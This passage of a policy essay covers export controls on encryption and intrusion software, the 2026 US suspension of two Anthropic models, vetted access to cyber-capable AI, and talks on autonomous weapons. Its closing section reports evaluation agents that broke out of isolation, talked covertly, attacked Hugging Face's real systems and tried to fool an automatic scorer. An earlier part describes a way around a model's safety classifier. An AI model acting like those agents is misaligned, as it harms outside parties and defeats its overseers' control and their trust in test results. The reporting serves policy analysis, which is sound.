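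The controls were also easy to evade. The State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. PGP's publishers later shipped their code abroad as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

Officials still had a serious case for the controls. Most foreigners used whatever encryption came with their software, so weak defaults could preserve a lot of intelligence gathering even if determined users found stronger encryption. It is hard to say how much they preserved, since intelligence agencies do not publish such figures. In 1996, a US National Research Council committee that included some members with security clearances concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

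In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. Few foreign buyers wanted encryption products whose keys the American government might get.

The department made an exception for banks in 1997. Browser makers put 128-bit encryption into their export versions but kept it locked unless a website presented a special certificate, which only approved institutions could buy, an early form of vetted access. A free program called Fortify soon unlocked the strong encryption for every site.

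By then the courts, the software industry and many members of Congress were pressing for change. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, although the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to nearly every country after one technical review. It also let programmers publish free source code online if they notified the government.

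Software still supported the weak ciphers after the export rules that had required them ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including the National Security Agency's own site, into falling back on 1990s export-grade keys, which took a few hours to break on rented computers.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The next controls were initially aimed at a better target, the hacking software European companies had sold to governments that used it against dissidents. In 2012, for example, researchers identified FinFisher, a commercial spying program, in emails sent to Bahraini activists.

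In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, added such products to their common list. The arrangement is voluntary. Members agree on the list by consensus, and each applies it through its own law.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 amendments defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The definition excluded debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

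The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical information) for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, partly because controlling it would have made anyone crossing a border with an infected laptop an exporter.

This wording also described much of the work of security researchers. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes a small program that defeats a device's protections and makes the device run new instructions. An explanation of how to build that program is arguably technology for developing intrusion software. Companies hired to test networks by attacking them also use products that generate and deliver such programs.

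In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States as an export to that colleague's country, so the rule could have obstructed conversations between engineers in the same office. Licences also take weeks to obtain, and attacks can spread within hours.

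The controls did some harm even when no licence was denied. Later in 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how the controls applied to the flaws contestants would reveal. The makers of the targeted phones would have received details of those flaws so they could fix them.

The control did give governments some power over the companies it was meant for, which they would have lost by abandoning it entirely. Documents stolen in July 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, showed that it had dealt with repressive governments. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to apply for approval for each sale.

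The United States dropped its draft rule and renegotiated the control with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", provided the exchange is with people or organisations responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix.

### One flaw, sent to several people

Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan, then writes a program to demonstrate it and an explanation of how the program defeats the router's protections. The European Union applied the 2013 control from the end of 2014 and the 2017 exemptions from December 2018.

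| What she sends abroad | Before the exemptions | After them |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation, to the router's maker | Probably needs a licence | Exempt |
| The finished demonstration program, to the maker | Not itself on the list, but its source code may count as technology | Exempt even if it counts as technology |
| A tool that generates such attacks automatically, to the maker | Needs a licence | Still needs one, because the exemption covers only technology |
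| The explanation, to a broker who sells attacks to governments | Probably needs a licence | Still needs one |
| The explanation, published for everyone | No licence | No licence |

Before the change, the researcher could lawfully tell everyone about the flaw in the router, including attackers, because the rules had a general exemption for public information. Privately telling the one company able to fix it might have broken the law.

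The exemption depends on purpose, like the one for space-tracking radars in the ABM Treaty. It is easy to check who makes the router, but harder to be sure that the maker will use the report only to repair it. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and in 2022 Microsoft linked this rule to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. Lawfully disclosing a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer can therefore also help an intelligence service.

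The United States finally applied the control in a rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule included a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Exports to most destinations need no licence. Exports to government users in many countries of concern usually do. So do exports to private recipients in China and Russia, unless they are for vulnerability disclosure or incident response or the recipient is, for example, a bank. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission.

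Permission distinguishes security testing from intrusion better than technique does, because a hired tester and an intruder may type the same commands. AI companies now use much the same criterion.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation received it for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page. More than 40 other organisations got access, with up to $100 million in usage credits for the whole project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries on 2 June.

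A week later it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

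The cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's June statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this routinely, but attackers can also use the flaws it uncovers.

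Anthropic tested older models and found that several could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the order protected very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials who believed that a criminal could gain access to a new class of attacks would also have had good reason to act before settling the details.

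The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was regulation 744.22(b), which covers cases with an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless required a licence for every foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown considers the concern about foreign military intelligence reasonable given the models' reported abilities, but finds no precedent for such a broad rule.

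It was also unclear whether anything had been exported. Unlike someone who downloads an encryption program, a user who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, and the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 1996 the Commerce Department had written a specific rule treating encryption code on a website open to foreigners as an export. It had no such rule for hosted AI models, and had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export.

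Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that a rival could copy a model's abilities by training another model on thousands of its answers. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. The analogy seems to favour Anthropic's customers, one of whom sued on 23 June. A new law, such as the one proposed in a bill in Congress, would give the government a stronger legal basis for controlling hosted models.

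On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put them at around 100 organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

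Foreign defenders waited longest for Mythos 5. The 26 June approval covered American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. The immediate harm was probably small, because partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days before the order. Anthropic also said its other models were unaffected, which suggests partners kept Mythos Preview. But hospitals and power companies abroad now know that the US government can cut off their access to a security tool in an evening.

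The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. The argument fits PGP better than Fable 5, because a hosted model has an effective chokepoint in the company's own servers. Anthropic had shut both models down by midnight, but it had no way to tell one user from another.

The settlement also had a downside for ordinary users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the company says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

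### How vetted access works

Companies offer vetted access because blocking dangerous requests also blocks legitimate ones, and they can refuse fewer requests when they know who is asking. By August many defenders were reporting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. It removes the filters around the general models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and testing patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security, and is for teams whose authorised work includes developing attacks.

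OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0 per cent. So Blue members get help with ordinary security work but hardly any with proving how far an attacker could get, though such proof sometimes persuades a manager to pay for the repair.

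Individuals and organisations can apply to either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires them to state in a legal document how they will use the model, limits them to approved uses and monitors their activity. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that stops anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

Anthropic chose Glasswing members whose code many other organisations depend on. It estimated that, for most of those that joined in June, a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people. New members must also meet Anthropic's security requirements. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets individual professionals use Anthropic's models without certain safeguards.

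These arrangements resemble a capped and declared exemption, with a company as the inspector. The company has one advantage over the chemical weapons inspectorate, since every request passes through its servers and it can close an account at once. But it sees only the request, so if a member asks for a working attack on a water utility's control software, the company may not be able to tell whether the utility has given permission.

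OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of strongly defended targets without human direction. OpenAI released Astra widely but at first reserved its advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them, so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen well.

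On 5 November OpenAI introduced a specialised successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which went first to a limited number of Red customers. Vetting reduces the danger from malicious users but not from a model that exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into systems during tests that summer. The company therefore also trained this model to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

### What defenders gained

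The best evidence is the number of flaws found. Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software in the project's first month or so, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

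Repairs have been much slower where volunteers maintain the software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. Outside experts checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious and confirmed about 91 per cent as real flaws, but only 62 per cent as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early, since maintainers usually get 90 days, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

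The later figures are not much better. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch and counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 per cent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That percentage is a little misleading, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone. Of the roughly 2,300 that it had reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, maintainers had fixed about 9 per cent. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two numbers. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

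Security expert Bruce Schneier is more dismissive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a fantastic PR move, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That secrecy also means outsiders have to wait months to check the company's claims.

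OpenAI seems to have had more success by sending patches with its findings. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted by maintainers. The comparison is rough because the two companies count different things, but a maintainer with limited time can do more with a tested patch than with another report.

Reports on GPT-6 Cyber conflict about what happened to the flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites CyberScoop as reporting that the model developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that their owners had patched them. It also cites TechCrunch as describing 948 *potential* issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches, at a cost of $1.2 million. On either account, the cost was under $1,300 per issue, which would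 be cheap for defenders and criminals alike.

Fewer successful attacks would be the real test, but the evidence is limited to scattered cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's national response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router operating system. The team confirmed that MikroTik's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. A bank taking part in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. No published study compares break-ins at organisations with and without access to such models.

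### Who is left outside

The case for selected access is that it gives defenders a head start. If a company released such a model to everyone at once, attackers could begin searching for flaws on the same day as defenders, who have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. A few months' lead lets the makers of widely used software repair it first.

Outsiders benefit when they use the same software. A small bank outside Glasswing gets the repaired Firefox with its next update. But nobody in Glasswing will repair the payment system that the bank's own programmers wrote in 1998. Patches can even put the bank at greater risk until it installs them, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack those who have not updated.

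ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that no European institution had access to the model in late May, although the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had received a briefing. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that lack of access was "no excuse for doing nothing" and made it more important to act (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2026). The Forum also noted that larger banks were sharing findings to warn smaller ones. These warnings help with software that many banks use, but are less useful for a bank's own code.

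Access has since widened. OpenAI has provided its cyber models to the EU's cybersecurity agency, to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and to Ukraine's digital ministry. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for community banks, local governments, infrastructure operators and others. It plans to extend its support for infrastructure defenders beyond the United States to partner countries. Access still follows American alliances fairly closely, which makes sense for an American company but gives little help to hospitals in other countries.

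Access can also leak. Suppose 200 organisations each give 20 employees an account, and each account has a one in a thousand chance of falling into hostile hands during a year. There is then about a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. A headline on the aggregator Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* mentions a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, but a headline is thin evidence. Anthropic certainly failed to keep the model's existence secret. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft announcement two weeks before the launch.

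A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, because the thief can use the model only until the company notices. Vetting faces a greater problem from models of similar strength whose weights anyone can download. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from such open models. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models in Mythos's class within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, and an American licence requirement would not extend it if the next such model came from a foreign company.

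## Defensive systems in the talks on autonomous weapons

Vetting the users of a powerful tool does not limit what the tool may do without human approval. Governments have debated such limits in Geneva since 2014, in talks on weapons that select and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

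### Why ship and base defences are the hard case

Many warships carry Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun in service since 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, picks one, fires at it, checks whether it has hit and moves on to the next. The crew can stop the gun but does not have to approve each burst.

Officers on a ship would rarely have time to approve each shot its defensive gun fires at incoming missiles. A missile that skims the waves may come over the horizon only about 25 kilometres from the ship. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 800 metres per second in 31. The gun has a range of about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds. If six missiles come within range over ten seconds and an officer needs three seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take 18 seconds.

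Israel's Iron Dome raises a similar problem on land. It calculates where each incoming rocket will fall and does not intercept those heading for open ground. According to public accounts, an operator approves the launches, but someone who approves dozens of them in a few seconds is mostly relying on the computer's calculations.

Hardly anyone at the Geneva talks wants to get rid of these defensive weapons. They protect people, fire mainly at objects and operate near a crew that can watch them. But they select targets and attack without human approval, which is what campaigners mean by a "killer robot". They have also hit friendly aircraft. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American plane that was towing its practice target, though both airmen ejected. In 2003 American Patriot batteries supervised by crews misidentified a British and an American aircraft over Iraq as missiles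 and killed three airmen.

An exemption for everything "defensive" would cover Phalanx, but also much else. Suppose a government sends armed drones over a neighbour's territory to find and destroy missile launchers without human approval for each attack. It could call this defence with some justification, since a destroyed launcher cannot fire at its cities. But the same drones would be well suited to a surprise attack, because they would destroy the missiles the neighbour needs to retaliate. Such drones are plausible, since Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, already circles an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects.

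### The wording of four sets of rules

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, defines these weapons by what they can do. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers any system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The draft mentions "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but names none. The July 2024 draft listed types of systems it excluded, manually guided weapons among others, according to comments by the British group Article 36 (2024).

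On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the definition does not depend on what a system is for, although some delegations had wanted it to. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. He added that a system's design purpose and "primary function" are irrelevant, and that the group had considered proposals based on them but not adopted them. Earlier that week, Ireland had called the words "designed to" a loophole, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

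South Korea proposed adding the words "with lethal force or causing death to a person". On the chair's reading, this would make little difference even for a gun that shoots only at missiles, because how a system engages is also judged by what it can do, and a Phalanx can kill a pilot.

A weapon that meets the definition can still be legal. The December draft prohibited using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. For other weapons that meet the definition, it called on states to restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and to ensure that people can switch the weapon off in time. The report the group adopted by consensus in September also requires human judgement and control and specifies how people should exercise them, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the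 High Contracting Parties*.

The December draft contained one exemption like those in the chemical weapons treaty. States were not to make or stockpile autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war, but could keep the minimum necessary for training and "the development of countermeasures", and had to destroy them afterwards. In September the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture, and without that ban researchers need no exemption to keep a few such weapons. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

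The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 has a more detailed exemption. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before developers start work on it and again before troops receive it. They don't have to review supervised systems used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" if the systems fire at equipment rather than people and protect a base or vehicle with operators present. (A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one at a time.) The exemption waives only the senior review, and commanders must still exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

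The 2023 revision of the directive also exempted supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. This broadens the idea of local defence, because an uncrewed boat can carry an exempt gun close to another country's coast. Sari (2026), writing on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the version of 25 January 2023, which suggests that it had not been replaced by 2026.

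The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would put stricter rules into law. It expressly counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person is supervising and can override it, and it would require a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks. It too would exempt some systems from advance review.

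The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Other systems could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. These are always military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC complained that the group's July draft had dropped an earlier restriction of this kind and had no ban on targeting people.

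Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, asks for much the same. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Under these criteria, it could accept a well-supervised Phalanx.

### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts launchers

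The table shows how the four sets of rules apply to a Phalanx firing at missiles and to the drone that searches a neighbour's territory for launchers.

| Rules | Main test | Ship's gun | Launcher-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS, as the chair read the text in 2026 | Capability, then limits on use | Covered, and lawful if the crew can limit its effects | Covered, and lawful on the same condition |
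| Directive 3000.09 | Supervision, target type, place, urgency | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior review |
| ICRC | Target type | Allowed | Passes, because a launcher is military by nature |
| Stop Killer Robots | Target type and human control | Restricted | Banned if nobody can meaningfully control it |

Only the American exemption clearly separates the gun from the drone, mainly because it considers where a weapon operates. The gun protects the ship it is mounted on, while the drone has to fly to its targets. The type of target distinguishes them much less, since missiles and launchers are both plainly military.

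A target test can also be too strict for the defender. In 2000 two men in a small boat full of explosives blew a hole in the American destroyer *Cole* and killed 17 sailors. A civilian boat is not a military objective by nature, however it is being used, so the ICRC's rule would not let the gun select it and fire by itself. That seems acceptable, because a boat travelling at 20 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover two kilometres, which gives an officer time to decide. Shop-bought drones carrying grenades would be harder to deal with, because it is also unclear whether they are military objectives by nature, and dozens may arrive at once.

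Limiting where a defensive weapon is placed also has a weakness, because it doesn't limit the weapon's range. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres will seldom hit anything that isn't close to the ship, but some naval missiles can reach more than 100 kilometres. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. A rule on local defence should therefore limit a weapon's range as well as its location. The *Vincennes* crew had approved the shot, so requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that such mistakes will be prevented either.

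Supervision is weakest in the cases that justify automatic fire. A Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds per second, so it fires about 150 rounds if its operator needs two seconds to notice a wrong target. The Shenzhen understanding on human control has the same difficulty with interceptors. Supervising a drone is harder still, because it may be hundreds of kilometres away and the enemy will try to jam its radio link. Schiff's bill would bar an uncrewed system that loses contact from choosing and attacking targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.

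A government could try to take the drone out of the Geneva definition by selecting the targets beforehand. The text excludes weapons sent against a specific target or "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people planning the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. Four launchers photographed that morning would probably qualify, but "any launcher in this valley" does not because it is a category.

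Ireland and Brazil objected that an officer's choice of target becomes outdated. A launcher that drives off at 60 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, though roads narrow it down. The drone then has to identify the chosen vehicle without human help, and it may select a similar one instead. The objection seems right, and a time limit on each human choice would address most of it.

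Türkiye brought purpose back into the discussion with a national statement that the text does not preclude autonomous functions "for self-protection" within mission parameters that a person has authorised. A ship's gun fits that description, but so might a drone that enters another country's airspace and destroys the air-defence radar that detects it. Whoever sent the drone would judge whether it was protecting itself.

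Other governments can see a gun on a ship's deck and estimate its range, but they cannot see whether the crew has switched it to automatic or which targets are listed in a drone's software. Limits on location and range are therefore easier to verify than a promise of supervision, though supervision may do more to prevent accidents.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Anews reported that the parties gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention.

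Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Nearly 100 states supported such negotiations, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners had asked for a protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

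The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop". Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye also opposes a binding agreement. The CCW works by consensus, so any of these states could block a binding agreement.

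The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. The previous review conference, in 2021, had produced only a vague mandate and ten days of talks for the following year. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for that outcome. The group now has an agreed text to work from, but the new mandate does not restrict any weapons in the meantime.

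Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. It would probably be stricter, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and those three operate many of the defences in dispute.

If the talks stay in the CCW, governments with such defences have good reason to ask for an explicit exemption, and the working definition still allows for one. An exemption that copied the American wording on local defence would cover the ship's gun but not the drone. Russia's position would amount to a full exemption, because each government would decide what control its own weapons need.

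### Defensive software that hits back

Network defence is often faster than missile defence, and its targets are harder to identify. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, both participants in a long-running US-China dialogue, proposed ways to deal with network defence.

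Reuters described the danger in its report on the two papers, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (The Straits Times). One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened.

For example, a criminal could break into a Chinese hospital's server and use it to attack an American power company. The company's defensive AI traces the traffic to the server and disables it. Software guarding the hospital records an intrusion from the United States and strikes back at the computers it came from. Both systems worked as intended, but each government now has evidence of a foreign attack on civilians. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, described this risk in 2014 when he said the National Security Agency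 was developing a program called MonsterMind that could retaliate automatically.

Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments use the phrase for the same amount of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

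Limiting the rule to important targets is difficult because the software may be unable to identify what it is attacking. From outside, a hospital's server can look like any other rented computer. A rule based on location would be simpler. Defensive software could act without human approval inside its owner's network, where it can block traffic, disconnect machines and install patches, but a person would have to approve anything it did to a computer outside that network.

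This rule would not hinder the defender much, because most of the work that needs speed happens inside the defender's network. Disabling the attacker's server may protect other victims, but it can usually wait an hour. The boundary is less clear when a company rents space in a shared data centre, so the rule would have to depend on who has authority over a machine rather than where the machine is.

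Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing hotline is very useful, because Chinese officials did not take American calls during the "spy balloon" crisis of February 2023. She wrote that Beijing may need days to agree on what to say. An automated exchange could be over in minutes, so a hotline would be more useful for preventing human retaliation afterwards than for stopping the software.

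## Safety tests and company pauses in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies and tried to deceive real people without being asked to. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, were testing the agents in cybersecurity evaluations to find out how dangerous the models could be.

A treaty exemption for all safety evaluations would have covered every one of these tests, including the conditions that made them risky. The evaluators had switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, given the models a target and told them to break in, sometimes thousands of times.

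### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research prototype it had never intended to release, and said GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

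OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

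Much of the fault lay in the test. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also denied the agents direct internet access but left them connected to a shared service for installing software, which had unknown flaws.

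OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had begun leaving each other messages through that service in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing it again, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

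The models' behaviour was also at fault. METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI's review of past training showed that the prototype had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings and cheat, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. In both reports' accounts, the agents attacked a real company to cheat on a test. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

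In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when tested with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This suggests that the stripped-down test conditions strongly affected the results, although OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products are safer than its experiments suggested.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

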